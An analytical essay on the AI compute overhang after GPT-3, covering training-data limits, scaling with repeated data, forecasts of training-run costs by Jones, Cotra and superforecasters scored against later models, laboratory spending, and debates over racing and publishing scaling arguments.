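Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revision, says that the 2022 paper predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. The revision estimates a larger stock of text for at least two reasons. It counts well-filtered web pages as good text, because models trained on them had by then outperformed models trained on hand-picked sources. It also allows for training on the same text more than once. Changing the definitions moved the forecast by four years, so it is only a rough guide to the date.

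The amount of text that exists has less effect on the date of the shortage, because demand grows so quickly. Including private messages and closed social media might raise the total to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this would delay the shortage by only a year and a half. Using people's messages would also gravely violate their privacy. Paying people to write more would hardly help either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

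### Training on the same text more than once

Most developers of large language models had trained on each passage only once, and some researchers advised against repeating any. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to measure how much repeating data hurts performance.

In one comparison, two models with 8.7 billion parameters were each trained on 178 billion tokens. One trained on text without repetition, while the other made four passes over 44 billion tokens and had a loss only 0.5% higher. For models with 4.2 billion parameters, repeating the data for up to about four passes made no significant difference to performance on a set of 19 language tasks.

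Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula for how much fresh text repeated text is worth. If a dataset has $U$ different tokens and the model reads it $R$ more times after the first pass, its effective size is

$$D' = U + 15U\left(1 - e^{-R/15}\right)$$

| Times the model reads the dataset | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 times the dataset |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 8 | 6.6 times |
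| 16 | 10.5 times |
| 32 | 14.1 times |
| No limit | 16 times |

Repeating text the first few times helps nearly as much as adding new text, but the gains fade quickly after about 16 passes. The formula overestimates the gains when the number of passes is very large, and some models that went through their data 44 times got worse partway through training.

Code can also supplement a limited text dataset. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of the ordinary text with Python code and found no loss of performance on language tasks. They expected that doubling a dataset with code and then training on it four times would work about as well as having eight times as much new data.

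These experiments used much smaller models than the runs Jones had in mind, and they repeated the whole dataset evenly. Uneven repetition can do more harm. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier study in which repeating 0.1% of the training text 100 times made a model significantly worse. Researchers were still working on the question in 2026, in papers such as *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* and *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*.

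### Runs 100 and 1,000 times larger than GPT-3's

Meta's largest Llama 3 model shows that there was enough data for a training run with a hundred times GPT-3's compute. It used about 120 times GPT-3's compute, which calls for about 11 trillion tokens at 20 per parameter, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion. Meta also used about 15 trillion tokens for the version with 8 billion parameters, nearly 100 times the recommended ratio. DBRX, another openly documented model from 2024, reportedly used 12 trillion. The makers of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra did not publish their token counts, but Villalobos and colleagues estimated that each model would have needed about 13 trillion if its makers followed the 20-token rule.

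A laboratory attempting such a run before 2024 would have had less text ready. The proportions DeepMind published for Chinchilla's training text imply that DeepMind's whole collection held about 2.35 trillion tokens. The table shows how much training that collection could have supported, according to Muennighoff and colleagues' formula.

| Compute compared with GPT-3 | Tokens needed | Passes over DeepMind's collection | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
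|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 trillion | 1.4 | 3.2 trillion |
| 100 times | 10 trillion | 4.3 | 9.4 trillion |
| 1,000 times | 32 trillion | 14 | 23 trillion |

Even in the last row, having 23 trillion tokens' worth of text instead of 32 trillion raises the predicted loss by less than 0.01 under either version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. This forecast is rough, because a model for the thousandfold run would have about 1.6 trillion parameters, nearly 200 times as many as the largest model in the repetition experiments. But it suggests that a laboratory with a good collection of text could have started without finding much more.

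More text was also available. If 10–40% of Common Crawl is usable, the archive contains 13 to 52 trillion good tokens, enough for a hundredfold run and possibly a thousandfold run without repetition. With four passes over the data, the thousandfold run would need only about 9 trillion different tokens. These figures describe the web in 2024, but Villalobos and colleagues thought it was growing by at most 10% a year, so there was probably not much less text in 2020.

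Data was therefore not a hard limit on the first hundredfold or thousandfold increase, and Jones was right not to expect one. In 2020, developers had yet to collect and filter the text, and they did not know that they needed so much of it or that they could safely repeat it. Text was much scarcer outside English. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, most languages have several orders of magnitude less text than a very large model needs.

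### Where text would run short

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that a compute-optimal training run would use the whole effective stock of text at about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 160,000 times GPT-3's compute. If developers instead train smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run, with five times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, they would reach that limit at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 19,000 times GPT-3's compute. At GPT-3's price per operation, these runs would cost about $800 billion and $95 billion. A laboratory in 2020 would therefore have run out of money well before it ran out of text, though this can reverse as computing gets cheaper.

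*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), a paper on models that generate text by a different method from GPT-3's, argues that training text must eventually run short. Text on the web grows roughly linearly, while the compute used in training grows exponentially. The paper goes too far in treating compute as effectively unlimited, since chips and electricity are limited. The need for text also grows only with the square root of compute. But the paper usefully points out that some kinds of text are already acutely scarce, including mathematics, medical writing, high-quality code and text in languages other than English.

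Models can produce text themselves. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues reviewed the evidence on training with synthetic data and found it mixed. Models that trained repeatedly on their own output produced increasingly uniform and unrealistic text, though mixing in human writing reduced the problem. Results were much better in areas where a program can check the output. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and its AlphaGeometry learned to prove theorems entirely from synthetic examples.

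Reinforcement learning applies the same idea to language models. The model tries to solve a problem, a checker marks the answer, and training makes successful approaches more likely. This requires problems with checkable answers but no new human text explaining how to solve them. OpenAI used the method for o1, its first "reasoning" model, which writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. Reinforcement learning improved the answers somewhat even at a fixed length, but most of the gain over ordinary models came from letting the model write much more, about 30 times as much in one comparison. Both gains came from extra compute rather than extra human text. The method is harder to apply to legal arguments or history essays, because no program can reliably mark them.

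## Forecasts of billion-dollar training runs and what happened

After GPT-3, engineering, chip supply and available text allowed for a training run about ten times larger within a year or so, and for much larger ones later. Between 2020 and 2022, several forecasters estimated how soon anyone would pay for such runs. Their figures ranged from $35 million by the end of 2024 to $1 billion immediately. Enough large models have appeared since then to judge how accurate these forecasts were.

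### The forecasts in checkable form

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | July 2020 | Runs 100 times larger than GPT-3's within months; $1 billion plausible "right now" |
| Jones, revised | Spring 2021 | A substantial chance of a run 10 times larger within 18 months |
| Cotra | 2020 | A $1 billion run by 2025, then spending doubles about every two years, up to 1% of GDP |
| Lohn and Musser | January 2022 | The 2018 trend in compute will soon become unaffordable |
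| Superforecasters | October 2022 | The largest run by the end of 2024 will cost $35 million |

Jones worked from the combined budgets of three technology firms and assumed executives would soon want to spend 1% of the total. Jones later treated 18 months as the upper limit of "months", so the deadline for the hundredfold run was January 2022. The $1 billion figure is harder to score because Jones called it plausible rather than likely.

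Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, needed a spending forecast for her "biological anchors" report, which estimated when developers could afford enough compute to train transformative AI. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a comparison by Hadshar, quotes her reasoning at length. For the years to 2025, Cotra extended the recent trend. A $1 billion run by 2025 required spending to double about every six months, which she thought was consistent with recent growth and with what a company like Google could pay. She expected several firms to approve runs costing a few hundred million dollars based on promising research alone. She also gave two earlier milestones, a run of at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and one of at least $80 million by the end of 2021.

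For later years, Cotra worked backwards from an estimate of $100 billion for a final training run in 2040. The largest technology companies each held at least $50 billion to $100 billion in cash, and their market values were about ten times as high. If a company could borrow 10–50% of its market value for a project that might transform the economy, it would have another $100 billion to $500 billion. Cotra assumed that a whole project costs 2 to 10 times as much as its final training run, which led her to the $100 billion figure. Growing from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years takes 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.3 years. She capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's annual output, based on comparisons with the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP over five years, and Apollo, which cost about 3.6% over its four peak years.

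CSET's *AI and Compute*, by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, asked how long the trend that OpenAI reported in 2018 could last. Suppose the largest training run costs $5 million in May 2020 and its compute doubles every 3.4 months at a constant price. The cost passes $1 billion after 7.6 doublings, in July 2022, and passes the annual output of the United States, about $23 trillion, after 22 doublings, in the second half of 2026. If the price of computing instead halves every 2.5 years, the second date comes less than a year later.

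The lowest forecast came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. About 30 of the superforecasters forecast the compute cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. Their median forecast was $35 million, and the median of their 95th percentiles was only $70 million.

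According to Hadshar, the low forecasts came from multiplying current costs by a modest factor. One team wrote that training costs had stayed at about $10 million for years. Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, or argued from DeepMind's Chinchilla result that a shortage of text would keep models small. One team expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla. Another noted that a run in 2021 would have needed to cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion to stay on the old trend, and took GPT-3's $4.6 million as a sign that growth had flattened.

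### Runs from Gopher to Grok-3

Comparing costs across several years requires one method for all the models. The table below uses rental prices. For models up to 2023 it assumes A100 chips that deliver 105 useful teraflop/s and cost $1.50 an hour. At that rate, GPT-3's training compute costs

3.15 × 10²³ ÷ (1.05 × 10¹⁴) ÷ 3,600 × $1.50 ≈ $1.25 million.

The cost estimates for later models are based on H100s that deliver 400 useful teraflop/s at $2 an hour, which would lower the cost of GPT-3's compute to about $440,000. Google and DeepMind used their own TPUs, so the figures for their models are what the same amount of computation would cost on Nvidia's chips.

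| Model | Announced | Compute compared with GPT-3 | Cost of final run | Cost method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 1 | $4.6 million | V100 rental (Li's estimate) |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 2.7 times | $3.4 million | A100 rental |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 1.6 times | $2 million | A100 rental |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 8 times | $10 million | A100 rental |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 65 times | $81 million | A100 rental |
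| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | About 160 times | $200 million | A100 rental |
| Llama 3 405B | July 2024 | 120 times | $53 million | H100 rental |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | Over 1,000 times | Over $440 million | H100 rental |
| Most expensive run with a public estimate | By July 2026 | – | Hundreds of millions, about 10 times GPT-4's | Hardware value used up, plus energy |

The compute figures for GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Grok-3 are outside estimates, because the developers did not publish parameter or training-token counts. The cost estimates are even rougher. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. That range alone means a run 1,000 times larger than GPT-3's could cost anywhere from $330 million to $660 million.

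Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put the cost of training GPT-4 at "more than" $100 million. His figure came without a breakdown and may include experiments, but it is close enough to the rental method's estimate of $81 million to suggest that the method gives roughly the right scale.

The last row comes from Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart of Epoch AI's estimates in 2023 dollars. Epoch AI's method gives estimates about half as high, on average, as those based on rental prices, so this row isn't directly comparable with the others.

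xAI's Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Its announcement came 57 months after GPT-3's. A thousandfold increase over that period is a doubling every 5.7 months.

### Scoring the forecasts

By January 2022, the deadline in Jones's forecast, the largest known run had used 2.7 times GPT-3's compute, not the forecast 100 times. Google passed 100 times with Gemini Ultra in December 2023, 41 months after Jones's post, and Meta did so with Llama 3 in July 2024. Jones had named Google and Facebook as the likely firms, but the first model to come close was from OpenAI, which Jones had not had in mind as the rich newcomer.

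Jones's revised forecast did better if its eighteen months are counted from the spring of 2021. That period ended in the autumn of 2022, by which time PaLM's training had used 8 times as much compute as GPT-3's. If the months are counted from the original post, the deadline was still January 2022, and the revised forecast also failed.

Cotra's forecasts were too high, but less so than Jones's. Nobody is known to have met her milestones for 2020 and 2021, though GPT-4 roughly matched the 2021 figure of $80 million about a year late. She forecast $1 billion for 2025, when Grok-3's final run cost somewhat over $440 million at rental prices, or perhaps half that by Epoch AI's method. Her conservative alternative of $300 million was about right. In 2022 she became less confident in the $1 billion figure because technology shares had fallen. That adjustment made her forecast more accurate, even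 though share prices were a poor guide to what came next.

Unreleased models make this forecast harder to score. Cotra was forecasting when developers would complete a run, even if they did not announce it, and she guessed that private runs might be 2 to 8 times larger than AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*. A larger secret run could mean her forecast was more accurate than it appears, but there is no public evidence of one that cost $1 billion by 2025.

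The superforecasters, by contrast, guessed too low. At rental prices, GPT-4 cost more than twice their median forecast for the end of 2024 and more than the $70 million they considered an extreme outcome. Hadshar noted in 2023 that Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run had already passed the median. OpenAI announced GPT-4 less than five months after the forecasts closed, so it was probably training the model, or had finished, while the superforecasters were debating.

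Their longer forecast fared worse. They expected spending on the largest run to double only every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050, which implies

$35 million × 2^(26/8.4) ≈ $300 million in 2050.

Grok-3's training cost at rental prices passed that amount in February 2025, a quarter of a century early. The tournament's experts, most of whom did not specialise in AI, tended to give forecasts about an order of magnitude closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' were.

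Lohn and Musser's warning about the old trend was sound. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after GPT-3, the largest run in February 2025 would have used about 110,000 times as much compute as GPT-3. That would have cost over $500 billion at GPT-3's price per operation, or nearly $50 billion on rented H100s. The largest known run used about a hundredth of that compute. Compute still grew more than fourfold a year, on budgets that large firms could meet.

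| Forecast | Size of the largest run | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, 2020 | Right that 100 times was possible | Too high for that size by the time it happened | About two years too early |
| Cotra, 2020 | Not forecast separately | About twice too high at rental prices | Too early by at least a year |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Right that the old pace would fail | Right that it would become unaffordable | Right about the next few years |
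| Superforecasters, 2022 | Not forecast separately | Less than a fifth of Gemini Ultra's rental cost | About 25 years too late for $300 million |

Cotra was closer on the growth rate of spending than on its level. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) drew on a report card by John Crox, who had compared a later version of her model with Epoch AI's data. Crox judged her forecast of spending growth to be close but found a much larger error in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. She had assumed improvement of about 30% a year, and Crox put the real rate at 200%.

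Over five years, a 30% rate makes compute about 4 times as effective, and a 200% rate about 240 times. A developer in 2025 with $440 million could therefore have trained a much stronger model than Cotra would have expected from $1 billion. She based her rate mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, then lowered it. Astral Codex Ten warns that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, which makes the 240-fold figure very uncertain. Even with that uncertainty, spending alone was a poor guide to what developers could build.

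### When a run costs $1 billion

In June 2024, the best evidence suggested that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend in costs continued. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated costs for 45 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Counting hardware depreciation and energy, they found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). At cloud rental prices, it had grown 2.6-fold a year.

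GPT-4's cost provides a check on the date. Half its rental cost is about $40 million. If that amount grows 2.4-fold a year from March 2023, it reaches $1 billion in late 2026. The ends of the growth rate's confidence interval give early 2026 and late 2027.

Other estimates of the growth rate are a little higher. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gives a rate for the largest models that works out to 2.8-fold a year. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, told Fortune that costs were roughly tripling each year while compute grew fourfold.

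The newest figures are somewhat below the trend. According to Poleg, the cost of the most expensive run grew about tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, while growth of 2.4-fold a year would have made it about 18-fold. Starting from $40 million, the cost would be $400 million at the observed growth and $740 million on the trend. The gap may partly reflect missing data, because the chart covers only models for which Epoch AI has a cost estimate and so omits runs that firms keep secret. No run with a public estimate had reached $1 billion on this measure by July 2026, but it remains plausible that one will in 2027.

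Executives have talked about larger sums. According to Fortune, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in August 2023 that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model." He knew more about laboratories' plans than outsiders did, but he also had to persuade investors to fund his own company's plans. Public estimates don't support either figure for final training runs, but he may have been close if he meant the cost of the hardware that a laboratory must buy to train the model.

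### Final runs, clusters and research budgets

Whether the forecasts by Jones, Cotra and the superforecasters seem right depends on what counts as the cost of a training run.

| What counts as the cost | Evidence on the $1 billion mark |
|---|---|
| Hardware value used up in the final run, plus energy | No public estimate had reached it by July 2026 |
| The final run at rental prices | Perhaps $800 million by July 2026, if the usual ratio of two holds |
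| The purchase price of the cluster | Passed by 2024, and possibly with GPT-4 |
| One laboratory's research compute in a year | Passed by 2024 |
| One laboratory's compute for all purposes in a quarter | Nearly $10 billion at Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026 |

Cottier and colleagues found that a cluster costs 10 to 100 times as much as the final training run, so GPT-4's would have been worth $400 million to $4 billion. xAI's Memphis cluster was clearly worth more than $1 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion in 2026. At that price, the 70 megawatts drawn by the Memphis cluster's 100,000 H100 chips correspond to $2.7 billion, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers.

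Epoch AI used the same measure in a forecast it made in 2025. It found that the price of the cluster behind the largest run had been roughly tripling each year, and in its median scenario that price reaches $200 billion in 2030. In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints and spending stops at $30 billion. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate work widely, and the largest cluster costs $1 trillion, a sum that Jones had doubted existing markets could raise.

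A $200 billion cluster is compatible with Cotra's path. If a training run costs 1% to 10% as much as its cluster, a run on this one would cost $2 billion to $20 billion. Cotra's path starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, reaching $5.7 billion in 2030, which is within that range.

Research budgets are also much larger than the cost of final runs, because they cover experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Denain and Wu compared the two at three companies, using their earlier estimates for OpenAI and the documents that two Chinese firms, MiniMax and Z.ai, published when they went public.

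| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Second half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI spent five times Jones's $1 billion on research compute in a single year, but only about $500 million on final runs for several models. The share of spending that went to final runs is uncertain for the Chinese firms, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

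The low shares may help explain why Jones's hundredfold run took so long. A firm that wanted to spend $500 million on a final run might first need to spend several billion dollars on research to learn how to do it well. Denain and Wu point out that a firm behind the leaders should need fewer experiments, since it can copy what has worked. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

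### Laboratories that spend billions a quarter

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 alone it spent nearly $10 billion, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, according to Epoch AI. Its spending was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. According to Epoch AI's page on who uses the world's AI chips, OpenAI had committed to spending around $50 billion on compute in 2026.

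Anthropic projected revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation for 2025, according to figures Epoch AI takes from the technology news site The Information. These projections imply costs of about $9.7 billion for the year, roughly what the company spent on compute in one quarter of 2026.

Most of these sums are weak evidence of what a single training run costs, because a company with many customers needs a great deal of compute to serve them. If a quarter of Anthropic's $40 billion a year went to research and a tenth of that to final training runs, those runs would cost $1 billion a year in total, and the largest would cost less. If half went to research instead, a single run could cost more than $1 billion. These shares are guesses, but they show how a laboratory can spend $10 billion in three months without having trained a billion-dollar model.

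The firms that own the data centres spend even more. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion. Jones's figure for Google, Amazon and Microsoft in 2020 was about $100 billion for research and capital spending combined. The later total covers a different set of firms, and some of it goes to data-centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Even so, the budgets Jones used to calculate the overhang had grown several-fold within six years.

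Companies also used outside financing. In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American data centres and chips, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind these plans. About $34.5 billion of it was for over a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses the lease payments to repay the lenders.

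Most of those lenders relied on more than Anthropic's promise to pay. Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders of the other $4.5 billion had no such protection and would be the last to recover their money, so they charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for the largest protected group. Another $15.2 billion paid for five data centres, with conditional support from Google.

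Epoch AI concluded that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. One company's loans aren't enough to prove this for the industry, especially as two much richer firms backed most of them. But Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies can borrow to fill that gap as long as lenders expect AI revenue to keep growing.

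Cotra had included borrowing in her forecast, though for a transformative project around 2040. Jones's estimate of how much could be spent was too low in one respect, because it counted only annual budgets.

### Errors about speed and errors about room

Training compute grew at least a thousandfold from OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to Grok-3. Rental prices suggest that this growth came from both higher spending and cheaper computing. The cost of the final run rose about 96-fold, from $4.6 million to about $440 million, while the price of each operation fell by a factor of about 10.

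Jones was right that developers could spend a hundred times more on a training run, but misjudged how quickly they would. The superforecasters made a more serious error by expecting the largest run to cost less than $300 million until the middle of the century. They underestimated both how much spending could grow and how fast. Lohn and Musser's report was about the pace of growth, and later growth is consistent with its main point. A reader who took the report to mean that spending was near its limit would have underestimated how much it could still grow, as the superforecasters did.

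The later spending is only partial evidence that the money was available in 2020, because by 2025 investors had seen ChatGPT and laboratories had revenue to show them. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft could each have paid $440 million in 2020, even if finding enough chips and making them work together would have taken longer.

Firms used up the spending overhang over about five years rather than in a sudden release, and throughout that time their growing budgets and more efficient chips kept adding to it. The cost trend that Cottier and colleagues measured begins in 2016, four years before GPT-3, and a single growth rate describes the whole period fairly well. The largest step between successive record models in the table, from PaLM to GPT-4, was an eightfold increase that took 11 months.

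## Overhang as a reason for urgency and for racing

In July 2020 nobody could know that firms would take about five years to use up the spending overhang. Anyone who believed Jones's forecast thought a model might arrive within months. That gave people worried about AI a reason to hurry to learn how to make such models safe, but it also gave people who wanted the profits, or feared who else might get them, a reason to hurry to build one first.

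### Safety research on language models

Jones chose to work on safety research. If a far stronger model could be built just by spending more money, and would share GPT-3's design, researchers could look for its faults in GPT-3. Jones (2021) made this case cautiously in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, a recruiting post for Anthropic sent to a mailing list that November while Jones was an engineer there. GPT-3 might not be dangerous itself, but it might already have some of the problems of later, more dangerous systems, and solving them early might help. Safety researchers, who had previously only been able to predict what could go wrong, could now run experiments. These needed up to millions of lines of code, and few people in the field had the skills to write it.

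Commenters on Jones's 2020 post disagreed about how much of the older safety research would still apply. One thought that much of it would help with a hypothetical kind of AI but not with the kind that companies were building. Another imagined a small organisation that had set out in 2010 to ensure that scaled-up versions of that year's best AI would be safe. Most of its results would have led nowhere once deep learning took over, but early successes might have brought in people and money that it could then have moved to deep learning, unless it had become a laughing stock or too set in its ways to switch. A third suggested that such an organisation could at least have built lasting datasets for predicting human preferences, since nearly every plan for safe AI involves predicting what people want.

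A contributor called TurnTrout listed reasons to continue research unrelated to GPT-3. Some researchers doubted that advanced AI would resemble GPT-3. Others thought that if it did, they had so little hope of making it safe that they should plan for the case where AI took longer. Changing fields also lowers productivity, and TurnTrout's example was a drop to 0.6 of the usual level for an extended period.

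That figure gives a rough test. Suppose that work on language models helps only if advanced AI resembles GPT-3, that a researcher's existing work helps only if it doesn't, and that both are otherwise equally valuable. If $p$ is the chance of a resemblance, a researcher who stays at 0.6 until advanced AI arrives should switch if

$$0.6 \times p > 1 - p, \quad \text{so} \quad p > 62.5\%$$

If ten years are left and productivity drops for only two of them, it averages 0.92 and the threshold falls to 52%. So a short deadline makes retraining less worthwhile. A researcher who took Jones's "months" literally had less reason to change fields than one who expected to have a decade, unless GPT-3 had also made the first researcher much surer about what advanced AI would look like.

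Jones was right about the kind of system to study, since the largest models since GPT-3, from PaLM to Grok-3, have also been language models. Solutions found in GPT-3 still may not work in its successors. Jones's error in timing did little harm, because someone who switched to studying language models in 2020, expecting a training run a hundred times larger within months, got about three extra years to learn.

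By Jones's account, almost nobody else switched. Interest had grown by the end of 2021, when Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had 500 applicants for a training programme with room for 30, though not all of them came because of GPT-3. One reader of the recruiting post complained that the field had been telling people for years "this is an emergency" while implying that they could do nothing to help unless they were exceptional programmers near San Francisco. Some of the people Jones thought had not reacted may have been unable to find a place in the field.

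### What the case for racing requires

The argument for racing is that a more capable model would be cheap to train, nobody has trained one yet, and the first developer to do so gets the reward. For a firm that only wants profit, the main further assumption is that its lead will last long enough to pay for the training run. A developer that says it is racing for everyone's benefit must also show that it is safer than its rivals and that they would have built the model anyway.

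These premises can be put together in a small model. Let $q$ be the chance that a rival builds the model if the developer holds back. Let $L$ be the chance that the developer keeps its lead if it goes ahead, and let $k$ be the risk of disaster under the developer as a fraction of the risk under a rival. Suppose that going ahead alerts the rivals, so that one of them builds the model if the developer loses its lead. Measured in units of the risk under a rival, holding back then carries a risk of $q$, and going ahead carries a risk of $Lk + (1 - L)$. Going ahead is safer only if

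$$L(1 - k) > 1 - q$$

A developer that would halve the risk and has an 80% chance of staying ahead should race only if the chance that a rival would have moved anyway is above 60%. If its chance of staying ahead is 50%, that figure rises to 75%. If it is no safer than its rivals, racing never reduces the risk. (The model leaves out the benefits of AI, which could justify a race on other grounds.)

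People discussing OpenAI on LessWrong disagreed about these quantities. One argued that because OpenAI capped its investors' returns, it was less likely than an ordinary company to misuse the first transformative AI. Another replied that OpenAI seemed to be trying to reach AGI as fast as possible, by a different route from DeepMind's, and might make it arrive sooner. They also disagreed about whether rivals would have built larger models anyway. One contributor said that all the large companies were aware of the advantages of bigger models. Another took Branwen's account of Google and DeepMind at face value and concluded that, without OpenAI, much larger models would probably not have appeared for years.

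Branwen's account makes a protective race hard to justify. If the prize was unclaimed because the richest laboratories did not believe in scaling, then $q$ was low and OpenAI had nobody to beat. Racing makes more sense if those laboratories were about to scale up, but then they had already noticed the prize, which contradicts Branwen's account.

In one respect, a large overhang also weakens the case for racing, because it lowers the barrier for everyone and so makes a lead hard to keep. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes the capacity that existed before ChatGPT: factories made close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and could shift to other designs, and vast amounts of text were already in digital form. The second firm to scale up could use those factories and that text as easily as the first.

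A mistake about timing would also have harmed a racing firm much more than it harmed a safety researcher. A $500 million training run that followed the advice published in 2020 would have wasted at least four-fifths of its compute on a model far too large.

### The dispute over publishing the argument

If rich firms held back from scaling up only because they didn't believe in it, a persuasive article could change their minds. A commenter under Jones's post raised this objection to a long comment there by Branwen, which explained that Google Brain and DeepMind had the means to overtake OpenAI but lacked the conviction. Another reader planned to share Branwen's comment on other sites, and the objector questioned whether it should get so much attention. The objector wrote that OpenAI was more altruistic than most laboratories and that the comment was "essentially a persuasive essay for why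 other groups should compete with them."

Jones answered that technology executives would easily think to ask why a competitor had a capability they lacked. Jones would be surprised if Google Brain and DeepMind were not already arguing about it. Jones was more puzzled by OpenAI's decision to let outsiders use GPT-3, which gave everyone stronger evidence than any comment could. Perhaps OpenAI had not expected such a reaction, or wanted to show investors how it would make money before asking them for $10 billion.

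The objector wasn't fully satisfied, because an executive can have a thought without changing a company's direction. That reply is fair, but it is in tension with Jones's own post, which said a $1 billion project only needed executives to think about language models differently. If that change in thinking was easy, Jones was right that the comment added little, but the overhang should also have disappeared quickly. If it was hard, a good argument might have mattered.

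The moderator habryka faced the same question when deciding whether to promote the post to more of LessWrong's readers. habryka worried that it might encourage companies to scale up without concern for safety, but promoted it anyway. When Jones asked why, habryka gave several reasons:

- Many people in machine learning already held this view, so a few more believers would make little difference.
- A clear statement of it could create common knowledge and help people coordinate.
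- The next article on the subject would probably say less about safety.
- Promotion would mostly reach readers who cared about safety, and the post had already spread on Hacker News, a popular technology forum.

The last of these is a good defence of promoting the post, but not of writing it. The first conflicts with Branwen's description of widespread disdain for scaling among researchers. habryka may have been right about the people who read such forums but wrong about the people who controlled budgets, on whom the hazard depended.

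In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the only secret about the atomic bomb worth keeping was that it could be built. According to Wiener, a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already halfway to finding it. This reasoning supports Jones's argument, because OpenAI gave away the equivalent secret about language models when it published GPT-3's results, two months before anyone on LessWrong argued about an overhang.

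Later spending also suggests that these arguments had little effect. No firm is known to have scaled up because of Jones's post or Branwen's comment. GPT-3's results seem to have led DeepMind to scale up, and ChatGPT's success led Google to do so, where arguments had not. The arguments could still have influenced decisions through unpublished conversations inside a company, so the evidence against a large effect is stronger than the evidence against a small one.

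The race that followed ChatGPT had the consequences the objector feared. Google accepted more risk, though a later note in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* exaggerates when it claims that the race panicked the largest firms into removing all their guardrails. According to Branwen, the race also ended DeepMind's work on Gato, a single model trained on many different tasks.

### Manhattan Projects and Sputnik moments

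A government could also see the overhang as a reason to act, and it has a bigger budget than a firm and more to fear from a rival. Scholars were already comparing AI research to the nuclear physics of the 1930s and suggesting that a Manhattan Project for AI might let one country reach AGI much sooner than the rest.

Branwen used the comparison mainly to attack complacency. *The Scaling Hypothesis* cites a 1940 *Scientific American* article, "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", which told readers to stop losing sleep over the atomic bomb. Britain had already begun its bomb project, and the first bombs exploded five years later. The example is a weak argument about AI, because Branwen chose it knowing the outcome and calm predictions that came true are easy to forget. But it does show that experts' calm is poor evidence that nothing is happening.

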